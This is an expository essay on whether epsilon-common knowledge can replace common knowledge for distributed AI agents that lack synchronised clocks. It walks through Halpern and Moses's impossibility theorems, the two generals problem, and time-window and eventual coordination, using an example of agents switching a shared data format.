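# Whether epsilon-common knowledge can replace common knowledge for AI agents without synchronised clocks

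## Agents, messages and what common knowledge means

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the concept to explain how separate agents act together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume argued as early as 1740 that coordination depends on people knowing what behaviour to expect from one another, and David Lewis gave the first explicit analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing the same fact. For example, every student in a class may already know that the instructor will be late, while thinking that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud to the class, everyone also knows that everyone knows, and so on, so the fact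 becomes common knowledge.

Computers that have to act together seem to need common knowledge, but mostly they cannot get it. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) proved that agents can reliably act at the same instant only if they have common knowledge that they are doing so. They also proved that slight uncertainty about timing prevents any new fact from becoming common knowledge, and they proposed weaker states of knowledge for agents to use instead.

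A running example will help us judge those weaker states. Suppose several AI agents, each on its own machine, together run a service that stores its records in an old data format, and they must all move it to a new one. While some have moved and others have not, they misread and overwrite each other's records, and the damage stays in the data. One of them, agent A, monitors the conditions for moving, such as whether a backup has finished and traffic is low. When A learns that conditions are right, it sends the others a message. The switching task is for all the agents to move on the basis of that message without causing this damage.

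Database engineers met this problem well before AI agents became a concern. In *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, Rae, Rollins and colleagues describe a Google database with hundreds of servers that share the same stored data. Each server holds its own copy of the schema, the description of how the data is laid out. The servers cannot synchronise, so they adopt a new schema at different times. Suppose the new schema adds an index, a lookup table that speeds up searches. A server on the new schema inserts a row and adds an entry for it to the index. A server on the old schema then deletes the row but leaves the index entry behind, because its schema doesn't include the index. A query that reads only the index will then return values from the deleted row.

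Language-model agents now work under similar conditions. Developers deploy them in groups that share infrastructure, and Abrahamsson (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, concludes from this that any state the agents share is a communication channel, whether or not anyone intended one. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, point out that testing often misses coordination errors such as deadlocks, which is a good reason to want proofs about what a group of agents can and cannot do.

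### Runs, points and knowledge

In this literature, what an agent knows depends on the information it has, not on what it would answer if asked.

Halpern and Moses build the definition from simpler ones. An agent's local history at some moment consists of its starting state, the sequence of messages it has sent and received, and its clock readings if it has a clock. A run is one possible complete history of the whole system, and a point is one moment in one run. They model the system as the set of all runs that the agents' rules and the network allow. If the network can lose messages, the set includes runs in which it loses them. If delivery can take anything from one to three seconds, the set includes runs for every delay in that range.

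Agent *i* knows a fact at a given point when the fact is true at every point, in any run, where *i* has the same local history and so cannot tell that point from the given one. The given point is one of these, so an agent can know only what is true. The definition credits an agent with knowing everything that follows from its history, even if the agent would never work it out. This makes it suitable for impossibility proofs, because a task that is impossible for agents with this much knowledge is also impossible for real ones. An agent that discards old messages knows less, and Halpern and Moses can model it by using its current state instead of its full history.

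In the switching task, let φ be the fact that A has sent its message. Suppose for now that there is only one other agent, B, and that the network may lose messages. When the message arrives, both agents know φ. But A's history is the same as it would be if the network had lost the message, in which case B would not know φ. So A does not know that B knows φ.

The formula Eφ means "everyone knows φ". Everyone may also know Eφ, which is written E²φ. In general, Eᵏφ means φ with "everyone knows that" repeated *k* times before it. Common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, holds when Eᵏφ holds for every *k*.

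Halpern and Moses also give a graph that makes these conditions easier to check. It has a dot for every point of every run, and a line joins two dots whenever some agent has the same history at both. Eφ holds at a dot if φ is true at every dot one step away, where a step may lead back to the same dot. Eᵏφ holds if φ is true at every dot reachable in *k* steps, and Cφ holds if φ is true at every dot reachable in any finite number of steps. Common knowledge of φ therefore fails at a dot if any finite chain of steps from it, however long, leads to a dot where φ is false.

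In the example, a chain of two steps leads to a case where A never sent the message. A cannot rule out that the network lost the message, and if it did, B cannot rule out that A never sent one. So Eφ holds but E²φ does not. If B returns an acknowledgement and it arrives, the chain grows to three steps, because B cannot rule out that the network lost the acknowledgement, and the original two steps follow from there. E²φ now holds but E³φ does not. Each further acknowledgement that arrives makes the chain one step longer without eliminating it.

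### The endless list and the equation

The endless list of conditions is not what makes common knowledge hard for a finite mind or machine to reach. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, observes that people easily hold infinitely many beliefs. Someone who thinks nobody has ever seen Santa Claus, for example, believes for every number *n* above zero that nobody has seen him exactly *n* times. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, give a technical version of the same point. When each agent has only finitely many possible states, common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough *k*, so the list is in effect finite. Common knowledge remains just as hard to reach in such systems.

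Halpern and Moses offer a second way to write the definition, which is closer to how common knowledge comes about. When a speaker tells a room that φ, the listeners do not learn Eφ, E²φ and E³φ one after another. They enter a situation in which everyone knows two things, that φ is true and that this very situation obtains. If X stands for the situation, then

X = E(φ and X),

where the equals sign means that the two sides are true at exactly the same points. The equation has more than one solution. A statement that is false everywhere solves it, because both sides are then false everywhere. Common knowledge of φ together with some further fact solves it too. Cφ is the solution that holds at the most points, the one that every other solution implies. Mathematicians call this the greatest fixed point of the equation.

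The two definitions agree because repeatedly substituting for X on the right-hand side produces the endless list one line at a time. Substituting "true" gives Eφ. Substituting Eφ gives E(φ and Eφ), which is the same as Eφ and E²φ, since everyone knows two facts together exactly when everyone knows each of them. The next round adds E³φ, and so on. Cφ holds exactly when the result of every round holds.

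Changing the E in the equation gives the weaker states of knowledge discussed later. If E means "everyone comes to know within ε time units" instead of "everyone knows", the greatest solution is ε-common knowledge. For some of these variants, the list and the equation are no longer equivalent, and Halpern and Moses keep the equation because it matches coordinated action.

Suppose that, in a given system, everyone knows a certain fact whenever it is true. Then, whenever it is true, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on, so the fact is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call this the induction rule.

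### The two generals

The best-known argument about common knowledge is usually called the coordinated attack problem, a story the computer scientist Jim Gray told in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost in the dark, or the enemy may capture him. On this night, every messenger happens to get through.

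General A sends B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. A cannot tell whether it arrived and knows that B will not attack without it, so A waits for an answer. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B cannot tell whether A received it and knows that A will not attack without it, so B waits as well. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A again cannot tell whether the message arrived, so A keeps waiting.

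This suggests that no number of messages is enough. We assume that each general follows a fixed protocol, a rule that determines what he does from his history and his clock. We also assume that neither attacks if no message ever arrives, and that the protocol is correct, meaning that whenever one general attacks, the other attacks at the same time. Induction then shows that no run ends in an attack, however many messages arrive.

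By assumption, there is no attack if no messages arrive. Suppose there is also never an attack in a run where *k* or fewer messages arrive, and consider a run with an attack in which *k* + 1 arrive. Take the last message to arrive, and consider a second run that is the same up to that moment, except that this message gets lost and so does everything its intended receiver sends afterwards. The sender's history is the same in both runs, because he hears nothing more in either. He follows a fixed rule, so he attacks in the second run as well, and since the protocol is correct, the other general attacks with him. But at most *k* messages arrive in the second run, which contradicts the supposition that such runs have no attack. So there is no attack in a run where *k* + 1 messages arrive either.

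So under any correct protocol, nobody ever attacks. The same proof applies to the switching task when the network may lose messages. If the agents must never disagree about the format, even for an instant, they will never switch.

Halpern and Moses use the induction rule to connect this with common knowledge. Let ψ be the fact that both generals are attacking. When ψ is true, A is attacking. His protocol makes him attack at every other point where he has the same history, and because the protocol is correct, B is attacking at those points too. So A knows ψ, and by the same reasoning so does B. Since both generals know ψ whenever it is true, the induction rule implies that ψ is then common knowledge. The generals therefore need Cψ to attack together, and they cannot attain it through messengers who might not arrive.

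A finite level of "everyone knows" is enough for some tasks but not for others. In the muddy children puzzle, *k* children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can tell that she is. The muddy children all answer yes the *k*-th time. To do this they need *k* levels of "everyone knows" that someone is muddy, and *k* levels are enough. Before their father spoke, they had only *k* − 1. With two muddy children, each sees that the other is muddy, but neither knows that the other sees any mud. The generals can also reach any finite level if enough messengers get through, but no finite level is enough for their task, which requires C.

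People find this hard to accept, and *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) describes a game designed to show that it can affect what players do. Philosophers often argue for the same gap from examples. In one that Lederman discusses, students each win $10 if they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If the professor tells the class that she grew up in Maine, the answer is obvious. If she whispers it to each student separately, everyone knows it but it is not public. She can also whisper that she is telling everyone, and then that she has told everyone that she is telling everyone. Each addition supplies another level of knowledge without seeming to make the fact public. Lederman doubts that such examples prove as much as philosophers think. People do little better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes, so readers may just doubt that the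 students could follow the whispers. I think the generals' case is stronger because the proof does not rest on intuitions about openness.

### Three demands on joint action, and two meanings of epsilon

The generals insist on attacking at the same instant, but many tasks don't require this. Fagin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of coordination. In perfect coordination, all the agents act at the same instant. In ε-coordination, they all act within ε time units of one another. In eventual coordination, if any agent acts in a run, every other agent also acts at some time in that run, with no limit on the gap.

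How closely together the agents must switch depends on what would damage the data. If a single record in the wrong format can ruin it, the agents must switch at the same instant. If the service can hold back new records for five seconds, the agents can switch within a five-second window. If every agent can read and write both formats safely, they only need to all switch eventually. Engineers can sometimes choose which of these requirements applies. Rae and colleagues broke each dangerous schema change into a series of smaller ones, designed so that servers on neighbouring versions could not corrupt each other's data.

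More time does not help the generals. Halpern and Moses prove that if messengers may fail to arrive, no protocol under which the generals ever attack can guarantee even that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. They note that giving up certainty does help, because under suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive, it is easy to design a protocol in which, if one general attacks, the other very probably attacks too.

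Common knowledge can be weakened in two ways, and writers often use the letter ε for both. In ε-common knowledge, ε is the length of the window within which everyone comes to know. In work on approximate common knowledge that goes back to the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, ε can also be the amount by which an agent's confidence falls below 1. An agent may be certain that the others will switch within ten seconds, or 99 per cent sure that they are switching now, and neither state implies the other. From here on, ε is always a length of time and *p* is always a probability, so the shortfall from certainty is 1 − *p*.

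A weaker state of knowledge replaces common knowledge in a task if agents that reach the weaker state can carry out the task to the same standard of success. If the weaker state is enough only for a relaxed version of the task, such as one that allows a gap of ten seconds or a one per cent chance of failure where the original allowed none, it has not replaced common knowledge in the original task.

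## Why uncertain timing prevents common knowledge

Common knowledge can be out of reach even when messages are sure to arrive promptly, unlike the generals' messengers, if the agents are slightly unsure how long delivery takes. Halpern and Moses show this with two processors, R2 and D2. It is common knowledge from the start that any message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends one message, *m*, which D2 is not expecting and which does not include its sending time. They exchange nothing else.

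### What each level costs

Suppose ε is one second and R2 sends *m* at noon. As soon as *m* arrives, D2 knows that R2 sent it. R2 cannot tell whether *m* arrived at once, so R2 does not know that D2 knows until one second past noon.

D2 can work out that R2 has to wait a second after sending *m*, but not when that second began, because R2 may have only just sent it. So D2 has to wait one second after *m* arrives to know that R2 knows that D2 knows. R2 must allow for *m* having arrived at one second past noon, in which case D2's wait ended at two seconds past. R2 therefore doesn't know that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows until two seconds past noon.

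Each later level takes another ε seconds, for the same reason. R2 reaches *k* repetitions of "R2 knows that D2 knows" only *k*ε seconds after sending *m*. If ε is one second, R2 reaches 3,600 repetitions after an hour. Common knowledge requires infinitely many, so R2 and D2 never attain it. A faster link only shortens the time between levels. Fagin and colleagues point out that the argument is the same for a message that is sure to arrive within a nanosecond.

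The chains of indistinguishable points described earlier also show this. Suppose *m* arrived at one second past noon. D2 cannot rule out that R2 sent it at that moment. If R2 had sent it then, R2 could not rule out that it would arrive at two seconds past. If it had arrived at two seconds past, D2 could not rule out that R2 sent it at that moment, and so on. Every two steps move the sending time one second later. So whatever the time is now, a finite chain leads to a run in which R2 has not yet sent *m*.

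This chain would exist even if R2 and D2 shared a perfect clock, because all its points have the same time of day and D2 would still not know when R2 sent the message.

### Everyone has to learn it at the same instant

In general, uncertain timing prevents common knowledge because all agents must gain it at the same time. If φ is common knowledge, every agent knows that it is, because Cφ satisfies the equation X = E(φ and X). Agents can know only what is true, so if even one agent knows that φ is common knowledge, then it is. Any one agent's history therefore determines whether Cφ holds, so if an agent has the same history at two points, Cφ holds at both or at neither.

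Suppose Cφ is false at one moment and true at the next. Every agent's history must then change between the two moments, in a way that lets the agent know that φ is now common knowledge. If one agent receives the news a moment later than the others, φ cannot have become common knowledge when the others received it.

The generals' case showed that agents who act simultaneously must have common knowledge that they are doing so. Fagin and colleagues prove more generally that if events that agents can observe in their own histories always occur together, those events are common knowledge when they occur. They also prove the converse, that agents always learn at the same moment that something is common knowledge.

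This argument assumes only two things about knowledge: that it depends on the agent's history, and that agents know only true things. Halpern and Moses prove their impossibility theorems for every definition of knowledge that meets both conditions.

### Lost messages, unlimited delays and small uncertainties

Their Theorem 5 is about networks that may lose messages, and it has two conditions:

- At any moment, it is possible that nobody will receive anything from then on.
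- An agent that has received nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time either.

The theorem is that if two runs have the same starting states and clock readings, and no message arrives before time *t* in one of them, then exactly the same facts are common knowledge at *t* in both. Messages therefore make no difference to what is common knowledge. The proof removes messages one at a time, as in the generals' case. Some facts can still become common knowledge without messages. For example, if all the agents share a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

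Theorem 7 extends this conclusion to networks that deliver every message but have no limit on the delay. It keeps the second condition above but weakens the first, requiring only that any stretch of time, however long, could pass without a message arriving. The proof of Theorem 5 also proves Theorem 7, because it does not use the first condition. In the switching task, Theorem 7 applies if agent B reads its messages only between jobs and a job can take any length of time.

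Theorem 8 covers systems in which every message arrives within a known time limit, as it does for R2 and D2. Its condition is temporal imprecision, which means that any one agent could be running slightly behind the others without any of them being able to tell. More exactly, for every run, every moment *t* in it and every agent *i*, there is some δ greater than zero such that, for any shift smaller than δ, another possible run exists in which everything in *i*'s history up to *t* happens later by that shift, while the other agents' histories and their timing are unchanged. The conclusion is stronger than in the other two theorems. A fact is common knowledge at *t* if and only if it was common knowledge at the start of the run, so no new fact can become common knowledge, including the fact that it is five o'clock.

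Halpern and Moses also show that a system has temporal imprecision if agents are slightly unsure when each of them started and a message can take any time strictly between a lower and an upper limit. In the shifted run, agent *i* starts slightly later, with its clock behind by the same amount. Messages to *i* take that much longer and messages from *i* take that much less time, so all agents send and receive the same messages at the same readings on their own clocks. Only finitely many messages have arrived by time *t*, so a small enough shift keeps all their delays within the limits.

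### The proof by shifting one agent

*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) turns this idea into a very short proof for two agents. In the model, time advances in whole steps, and at every step each agent sends the other a signal that can contain anything the sender knows. Each agent has a clock that counts from the moment it started, but doesn't know the true time. The delay in each direction is at least one step and stays the same throughout a run, but can differ between runs.

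Suppose time advances in one-second steps and agents A and B could be in either of two runs. In the slow-reply run, messages from A to B take one second and messages from B to A take two. In the slow-message run, messages from A to B take two seconds and messages from B to A take one. B also started one second later in the slow-message run, so its clock is one second behind. A's clock shows the true time in both runs.

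| Event | True time, slow-reply run | True time, slow-message run | Reading on the agent's own clock, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends a message | 0 | 0 | 0 (A's clock) |
| B receives it and replies | 1 | 2 | 1 (B's clock) |
| A receives the reply | 3 | 3 | 3 (A's clock) |

Neither agent can tell which run it is in, because A has the same history at the same true time in both runs, and B has the same history in both, only one second later in the slow-message run.

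Suppose that some fact is not common knowledge at true time *t* in the slow-reply run. B has the same history then as at *t* + 1 in the slow-message run, so the fact is not common knowledge there either. A has the same history at *t* + 1 in both runs, so the fact is also not common knowledge at *t* + 1 in the slow-reply run. Repeating the argument for each later time shows that if the fact was not common knowledge at time 0, it never will be.

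More messages do not help, because the shift moves all of them together. A and B can discover that a round trip takes three seconds, but not how the three seconds divide between the two directions. Gonczarowski and Moses's Theorem 1 holds for every run in which the two delays add up to more than two steps. If they add up to exactly two, the agents can infer from the round trip that each delay is one step, the shortest possible, and new common knowledge can then arise. The theorem needs this exception only because time in the model comes in whole steps, so there is a shortest possible delay.

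### An exact delay, or a shared clock and a date

R2 and D2 can therefore get common knowledge by removing the uncertainty, for example by using a link on which every message takes exactly ε seconds. If that delay is common knowledge, R2 knows when *m* arrives, and D2 can work out when R2 sent it. Neither has to allow for a slower or faster case, so there is no chain of alternative runs. Exactly ε seconds after R2 sends *m*, both learn that it has arrived, and the sending becomes common knowledge. This would work with any fixed delay, even one of a year.

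The other way is to use a dated message and a clock that both can read. R2 writes in the message that it was sent at noon. The message alone gives them no simultaneous event, because D2 receives it either at noon or one second later and R2 will not find out which. But both see the clock reach one second past noon at the same time. Each then knows that the message has arrived and that the other sees the same reading.

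R2 and D2 need both the date and the shared clock. Without the date, the chain of later and later sending times described above remains. Without the shared clock, the date is only a reading of the sender's clock. Even if A wrote its clock reading on every message, B still could not tell the slow-reply and slow-message runs apart. Theorem 8 does not apply to a system with a true global clock, because such a clock would reveal any shift. But Halpern and Moses consider some temporal imprecision unavoidable in practice. Real machines' clocks agree only to within some margin, and a shift smaller than that margin goes undetected.

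*On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) gives an independent proof of the Halpern–Moses impossibility and finds the same exception, which is that the state of the system becomes common knowledge when all the agents exchange their histories simultaneously at a synchronisation point. The paper also notes that standard models of distributed computing often assume some common knowledge from the outset, such as which processes are taking part. This is consistent with Theorem 8, because whatever is common knowledge at the start stays that way. In the switching task, developers can build the list of agents and the rules for switching into every agent before it starts, but they cannot build in the information that conditions have become right for switching.

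*What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) rejects the impossibility result, attributing it to one-way messages, and proposes that agents communicate through two-sided transactions instead. A completed transaction gives the two parties common knowledge of what they exchanged, and an incomplete one leaves both in their previous state. But a transaction can do this only if both parties register its completion at the same instant. Over links with uncertain delays, one party may find out slightly before the other, and Theorem 8 applies again.

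### Whether the model of time is too fine

These results seem to conflict with experience. Gonczarowski and Moses observe that because internet delays fluctuate, none of the new ideas raised in an online video meeting are common knowledge when it ends. Yet people leave such meetings and act on what they heard as if it were common knowledge.

Fagin and colleagues point out that whether a system has temporal imprecision depends on how finely the model divides time. At the scale of nanoseconds, there is always some doubt about when a message arrives. At the scale of minutes there may be none, and then common knowledge is possible in the model. To test whether the coarser model is good enough, they suggest specifying what the system is supposed to do and checking whether it also meets that specification in the finer model.

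They apply this to the muddy children puzzle. In the coarse model, all the children hear the father at the same moment. In the fine model, each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process what anyone says, and the exact time varies. Each child must answer yes if she knows whether she is muddy and no otherwise. A child who sees *k* muddy foreheads can do this in both models by answering no to the first *k* questions and yes after that. The coarse model is therefore adequate, but it would not be if the children also had to answer at exactly the same instant.

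The coarse steps must also correspond to something in the real system. Rounding every time to the minute would not be enough, because one child could hear the father just before the minute ends and another just after. The coarse model of the puzzle works because the father waits for every answer before he asks again, and no child hears another's answer before giving her own.

In the switching task, suppose A's message reaches the other agents within two seconds, and every agent switches as soon as it sends or receives the message. A coarse model can treat all this as one step. If the agents only need to end up on the new format, the requirement is also met in a fine model that includes the two-second gap. If no agent may handle a record while another is using a different format, the coarse model is misleading because it leaves out the gap, during which a service that handles 100 records a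 second would handle about 200. Holding back all records during the gap would avoid this, but only by relaxing the task. The coarse model therefore helps only when the task doesn't require simultaneity.

### Acting as if it were common knowledge

Halpern and Moses have another answer, which keeps the fine model of time but lets agents hold beliefs that are briefly false. Suppose that as soon as R2 sends *m*, it believes that the sending of *m* is common knowledge, and that D2 believes this as soon as *m* arrives. Halpern and Moses call these beliefs eager, and R2's can be wrong for up to ε seconds. They compare this with distributed databases, whose sites commit to the same transaction at slightly different times, leaving a short "window of vulnerability" in which their histories disagree.

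Beliefs like these are internally knowledge consistent if no agent ever observes anything that contradicts them. Formally, there must be a subset of the system's possible runs in which the agents' beliefs are always true and each agent can have every history that it can have in the full set of runs.

R2 and D2's eager beliefs pass this test. In the subset of runs where *m* arrives at once, both agents form their beliefs at the same instant, and the beliefs are true. If *m* takes a second, R2's history is the same as if *m* had arrived at once, and D2's history is the same as if R2 had sent *m* a second later and it had arrived at once. So neither agent ever learns that R2's belief was premature.

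The beliefs are internally consistent only because R2 and D2 can observe so little. Suppose they share a clock and keep logs. R2 logs sending *m* at noon, and D2 logs receiving it one second later. Either log alone is compatible with immediate delivery, but together they reveal the delay. If either agent sends its log to the other, the beliefs are no longer internally consistent.

In the switching task, agents have many more chances to notice that they did not switch at the same time. Suppose A switches when it sends its message and B switches when the message arrives. In between, B writes a record in the old format and A reads it. A now has evidence that B had not switched when it wrote the record, which could not happen if the message had arrived instantly. Eager switching avoids this problem only if nothing an agent produces before switching can reach an agent that has already switched.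 Halpern and Moses consider it safe to reason as if all agents changed phase together in protocols that work in phases and guarantee that no agent ever receives a message from the wrong phase.

An outside observer may detect an error that the agents cannot find even by pooling everything they know. *An Epistemic Perspective on Consistency of Concurrent Computations* (v. Gleissenthall and Rybalchenko, 2013) gives an example with two program threads that share a stored value, initially 0. One thread reads the value and gets 1, but the other thread starts to write 1 only after this read has finished, so the read returned a value that nobody had written yet. The threads' combined records do not show which operation came first, so they are compatible with an ordinary run in which the write preceded the read. An observer who saw the real order knows that something went wrong. The paper uses this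 example to separate two standard requirements on shared data. Sequential consistency requires only that the threads' combined knowledge does not reveal that the run was incorrect, while linearizability requires that this remains hidden even when the observer's knowledge is added.

Similarly, an auditor with an accurate clock could see A switch at noon and B write in the old format half a second later, even if the agents' records are consistent with a run in which they switched together. The discrepancy is harmless if the agents only have to keep their own records in order, but it matters if the operators rely on every record written after noon being in the new format.

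Damage can also go unnoticed by everyone. In the Google database described earlier, an index entry for a deleted row stays in the stored data even if no query ever returns it. The agents may then never have evidence that they were out of step, but the data is still damaged and the switching task has failed.

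## Epsilon-common knowledge and action within a time window

Agents that cannot learn something at the same instant may still be able to learn it within a short time of one another. Halpern and Moses introduced ε-common knowledge for this situation. Unlike eager beliefs, it never requires an agent to believe anything false.

### A window instead of an instant

Suppose a broadcast channel delivers every message to every agent in the group between *L* and *L* + ε seconds after it is sent. Any two agents therefore receive the same message at most ε seconds apart, and everyone knows this from the start.

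An agent that receives a message *m* knows that someone sent it. The agent also knows that every other agent receives *m* at most ε seconds before or after it does, and that each of them then knows all this too. Common knowledge has the same circular form, except that everyone has to know at the same instant.

Halpern and Moses write Eᵋφ for "within ε, everyone knows φ". It holds at a moment *t* if some interval of length ε contains *t* and each agent knows φ at some moment in that interval. The interval may begin before *t*, and the agents may know φ at different moments. Then ε-common knowledge of φ, written Cᵋφ, is the greatest solution of

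X = Eᵋ(φ and X).

The induction rule also holds for ε-common knowledge. If everyone knows a fact within ε whenever it is true, then the fact is ε-common knowledge whenever it is true. On the broadcast channel, let ψ be the fact that at least one agent has received *m*. Every agent receives *m* within ε seconds of the first agent to receive it, and knows ψ from then on. So Eᵋψ holds whenever ψ does, and ψ is ε-common knowledge from the first delivery. Since ψ implies that someone sent *m*, one message without acknowledgements is enough to make the sending ε-common knowledge too.

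R2 and D2 still need another ε seconds for each further level of knowing that the other knows, but they can have ε-common knowledge because its definition gives each level its own window, so the time allowed grows as fast as the time needed.

### Why the equation and not the list

For ε-common knowledge, the endless list is Eᵋφ, EᵋEᵋφ and so on. Cᵋφ implies everything on this list, but the list does not always imply Cᵋφ, as it would with common knowledge.

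One reason is that an agent can know two things in the same window without ever knowing both at once. Suppose an agent knows at noon that traffic is low. Half a second later, after traffic has risen, it learns that the others also knew traffic was low. Both pieces of knowledge can count towards the list, although the agent could never act on them together. The equation requires each agent to have a moment at which it knows both φ and X.

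A better list builds this requirement into each level: Eᵋφ, then Eᵋ(φ and Eᵋφ), and so on. Fagin and colleagues, who model time in whole steps, note that an endless list can define ε-common knowledge. A window then contains only finitely many moments, so some choice of moments must work for infinitely many levels, and therefore for all of them, because each level implies the ones before it. But Halpern and Moses treat time as continuous, and in that case every level of even the better list can hold without ε-common knowledge. An agent might know the first hundred levels at one moment in the window and the first thousand slightly later, but never all of them at once.

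These differences disappear if the fact is stable and agents forget nothing. A stable fact, such as "A has sent the message", stays true once it is true. An agent that learns such a fact continues to know it, so if each agent knows it at some point in the window, they all know it at the end. Eᵋφ then holds exactly when Eφ will hold ε seconds later, and both lists are equivalent to the equation. *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) uses the same two conditions to prove a more general version of this result.

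Agents can often make a fact stable, and so meet the first condition, by adding a time to what they report. For example, they can replace "traffic is low" with "traffic was low at noon on A's clock". The second condition is harder for an agent that discards old messages, because it may no longer know at the end of the window what it knew at the start.

### Acting within ε of one another

Fagin and colleagues connect ε-common knowledge to action through what they call ensembles. An ensemble assigns each agent an event that the agent can observe in its own history. In the switching task, the events could be "A switches" and "B switches". An ensemble is ε-coordinated if, whenever one of its events happens, all the others also happen within some interval of length ε that contains that moment. If ε is zero, all the events must happen at the same time.

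They prove that the match holds in both directions:

- For any fact φ, take the events "this agent knows that φ is ε-common knowledge", one for each agent. These events are ε-coordinated.
- If an ensemble is ε-coordinated, then whenever one of its events happens, it is ε-common knowledge that at least one of them is happening.

To prove the first claim, suppose B knows at time *t* that φ is ε-common knowledge. Agents know only true things, so Cᵋφ holds at *t*. By the equation, there is a window around *t* in which every agent comes to know Cᵋφ.

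For the second, suppose one event of an ε-coordinated ensemble happens at *t*, so the others happen within a window around *t*. Each agent observes its own event, so at that moment it knows that at least one event is happening. Whenever at least one event is happening, then, everyone knows it within ε, and by the induction rule it is ε-common knowledge.

So agents that always switch within ε of one another have ε-common knowledge that someone is switching. Conversely, agents that can attain ε-common knowledge of A's message can switch within ε of one another, because each can switch when it learns that they have ε-common knowledge.

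Halpern and Moses find the same pattern in some protocols for Byzantine agreement, where processors must agree on a value even though some of them are faulty. In these protocols, the correct processors all decide within ε of one another, so the value is ε-common knowledge once the first of them decides.

### What need not be true throughout the window

If φ is common knowledge, then φ is true now, but ε-common knowledge of φ guarantees only that φ is true at some moment within ε of now, which may be in the future.

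Suppose all the agents share a perfect clock and ε is one second. Half a second before noon, "it is noon or later" is already ε-common knowledge, because the window can extend past noon. The agents know this, although the statement is still false. An agent that acts as soon as it knows Cᵋφ may act too early. It can avoid this by waiting until it also knows φ. The agents will still all act within ε of one another because, by the equation, each has a moment in the window when it knows both.

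A fact and its denial can also both be ε-common knowledge. Suppose the agents all watch the same gauge, which shows low traffic until noon and high traffic afterwards. A one-second window around noon contains a moment when everyone knows that traffic is low and another when everyone knows that it isn't. No agent believes both at the same time, so we can't combine the two facts and conclude that, at some moment within ε, each agent knows both at once.

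Halpern and Moses show that ε-common knowledge satisfies two of the standard rules for knowledge and fails three. If φ is ε-common knowledge, then it is ε-common knowledge that φ is ε-common knowledge. Anything true at every point of every run is also ε-common knowledge. But what the group knows in this sense need not be true, the group need not know what follows from the things it knows, and it need not know when it does not know something. If the facts are stable and the agents forget nothing, the group does know what follows from the things it knows, because every agent knows all of those facts by the end of the window.

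The agents in the switching task can therefore have ε-common knowledge that A sent its message and that traffic was low when A did, but they cannot infer that traffic is still low when they switch. If the switch requires low traffic, traffic must stay low for at least as long as the last agent may take to switch.

### Eventual common knowledge

Some networks deliver every message but have no limit on the delay. An agent that receives a broadcast on such a network knows that every other agent has received it or will receive it, but doesn't know when.

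Eventual coordination corresponds to a state that Halpern and Moses call eventual common knowledge. Its equation has the same form as the one for common knowledge, with "each agent knows φ at some time in the run" in place of "everyone knows φ". That time can be past, present or future, and can differ between agents.

| State | When the agents know | Joint action it matches | Message delivery that is enough |
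|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | At the same instant | All act at the same instant | Every message takes exactly the same known time |
| ε-common knowledge | Within ε of one another | All act within ε of one another | Every message arrives, and delays vary by at most ε |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time in the run | If one acts, all act at some time | Every message arrives |

Each state in the table implies the ones below it, and ε-common knowledge with one window implies it with any longer window. The reverse implications do not hold. A broadcast channel whose delays vary slightly can create ε-common knowledge where common knowledge is impossible, and a channel with no limit on delays can create eventual common knowledge but not ε-common knowledge.

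### When messages may be lost

Neither ε-common knowledge nor eventual common knowledge helps the two generals. Theorem 9 of Halpern and Moses covers networks that may lose messages, under the same two conditions as their Theorem 5. If φ is never ε-common knowledge in a run where no message arrives, then it is never ε-common knowledge in any run with the same starting states and clock readings, however many messages arrive. The same is true of eventual common knowledge.

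The proof again removes messages one at a time. Suppose φ becomes ε-common knowledge in some run. By the equation, every agent knows this at some time. The proof counts the messages that arrive before the last agent first knows it.

In another run, the last of these messages is missing, but some agent other than its receiver has the same history and so still knows that φ is ε-common knowledge. As in the generals' case, repeating this step leads to the run without messages, where by assumption φ is never ε-common knowledge.

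Proposition 10 applies this to the generals. Suppose a protocol guarantees that if either general attacks, the other eventually will. Let ψ be the fact that at least one general has started attacking. Whenever ψ is true, both generals know it at some time in the run, because both eventually attack and each knows when he does. By the induction rule, ψ is then eventual common knowledge. In a run where no message arrives, neither general attacks, so ψ is never true and never eventual common knowledge. By Theorem 9, ψ never becomes eventual common knowledge in any other run, so neither general ever attacks.

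Therefore, if messages may be lost, the agents in the switching task cannot guarantee that they will all switch within a time window, however long, unless they would also switch without receiving a message.

The generals example also shows that the endless list is too weak to define eventual common knowledge, even for stable facts. Suppose every messenger gets through and the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever. Let φ be the fact that General A favours attacking. Each delivery adds a level of "everyone knows", so every level holds at some time in the run. But by Theorem 9, φ is never eventual common knowledge. A window of fixed length avoids this problem for stable facts, because everyone must know all the levels by the time the window closes.

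Lost messages can create ε-common knowledge, which is why Theorem 9 begins with a run in which no messages arrive. In an example from Halpern and Moses, R2 and D2 have perfectly synchronised clocks and a two-way link that may lose messages. Each sends "OK" at time 0. At every later whole second *k*, each sends another "OK" only if it has received *k* of them. Suppose one of R2's messages fails to reach D2 within a second. D2 notices and does not send its next message, so R2 knows about the failure at most a second after D2 does. If ε is one second, it is then ε-common knowledge that a message failed to arrive on time.

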